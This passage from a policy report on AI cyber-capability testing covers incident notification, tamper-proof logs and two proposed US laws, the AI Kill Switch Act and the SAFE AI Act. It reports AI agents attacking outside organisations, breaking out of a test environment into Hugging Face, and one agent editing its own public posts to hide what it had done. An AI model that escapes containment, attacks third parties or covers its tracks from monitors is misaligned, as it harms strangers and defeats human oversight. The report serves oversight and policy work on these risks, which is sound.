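Notification took much longer in the real cases. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July, three days after it found the incidents and about three months after the earliest one. AISI worked with GitHub to notify affected users. Lowenstein Sandler doubts that every organisation has a process like this, so the imagined company collects emergency contacts for the main code and package sites before the campaign starts. Anthropic had trouble contacting one of the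 organisations its models had attacked. In such a case, a hosting company or a national cyber agency might be able to pass on the message.

Lawyers may prefer to delay the notice. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks a breach of a website's terms may be the most immediate legal problem, and that American laws against unauthorised computer access may apply where agents entered real systems. The company therefore has its lawyers approve the notice's wording in advance, before there is any incident to hide.

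A useful notice also depends on records the agent could not alter. The agent in AISI's worst run edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless, so logs from the imagined campaign go to storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to existing ones. Before the first batch, the officer picks one trial run and tries to reconstruct it from the logs alone, including the agent's instructions, credentials and outside contacts. Lowenstein Sandler recommends a similar exercise and suggests asking which records would still exist after 90 days.

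An outside tester may not see a model's full reasoning. AISI received only summaries of its agents' reasoning from the models' developers, and warned that these might be less faithful than the reasoning itself. A tester that has to monitor reasoning should ask for the full text before agreeing to run the test.

### What two proposed laws would require

This plan does not need new legislation, but two American proposals would make parts of it mandatory. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had already resorted to an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. The new bill would create a direct power to do this.

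The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. It would cover companies that offer their models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days.

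After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill's definition of an incident is its weak point for cyber evaluations. The definition includes sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from a monitor and loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym was still structured testing, a term the bill doesn't define. The break-in, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill, might therefore not count as an incident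 under it. Congress could fix this by limiting the exception to effects that stay inside the test environment.

The bill also would not cover AISI, because AISI does not sell a model, and it would not cover a small testing partner. After a shutdown order, the company would have to notify the model's users, but not the people the model attacked. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, which is another reason to copy an agent's storage before erasing it.

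The bill was still pending on 6 August, when Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass it this year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). It will lapse if the present Congress ends in January without passing it. Moran has also proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would shorten the reporting deadline to seven days. It would also give the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, according to the opinion article *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

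The second proposal, the SAFE AI Act, goes much further. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Their outline, published on 19 November, included safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and would let states set stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is still a discussion draft.

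According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The evaluators could serve as the outside auditor in the imagined campaign, provided they were not also running the test. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

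Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give a company a financial reason to pay for barriers that mainly protect strangers. Liability might lead to disputes when a partner's mistake lets the developer's model out, as happened at Irregular, so the developer and the partner should agree in their contract on who pays.

The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately receive emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. The imagined company could complete nearly 40 campaigns, at about two weeks each, before government evaluators had to be on site.
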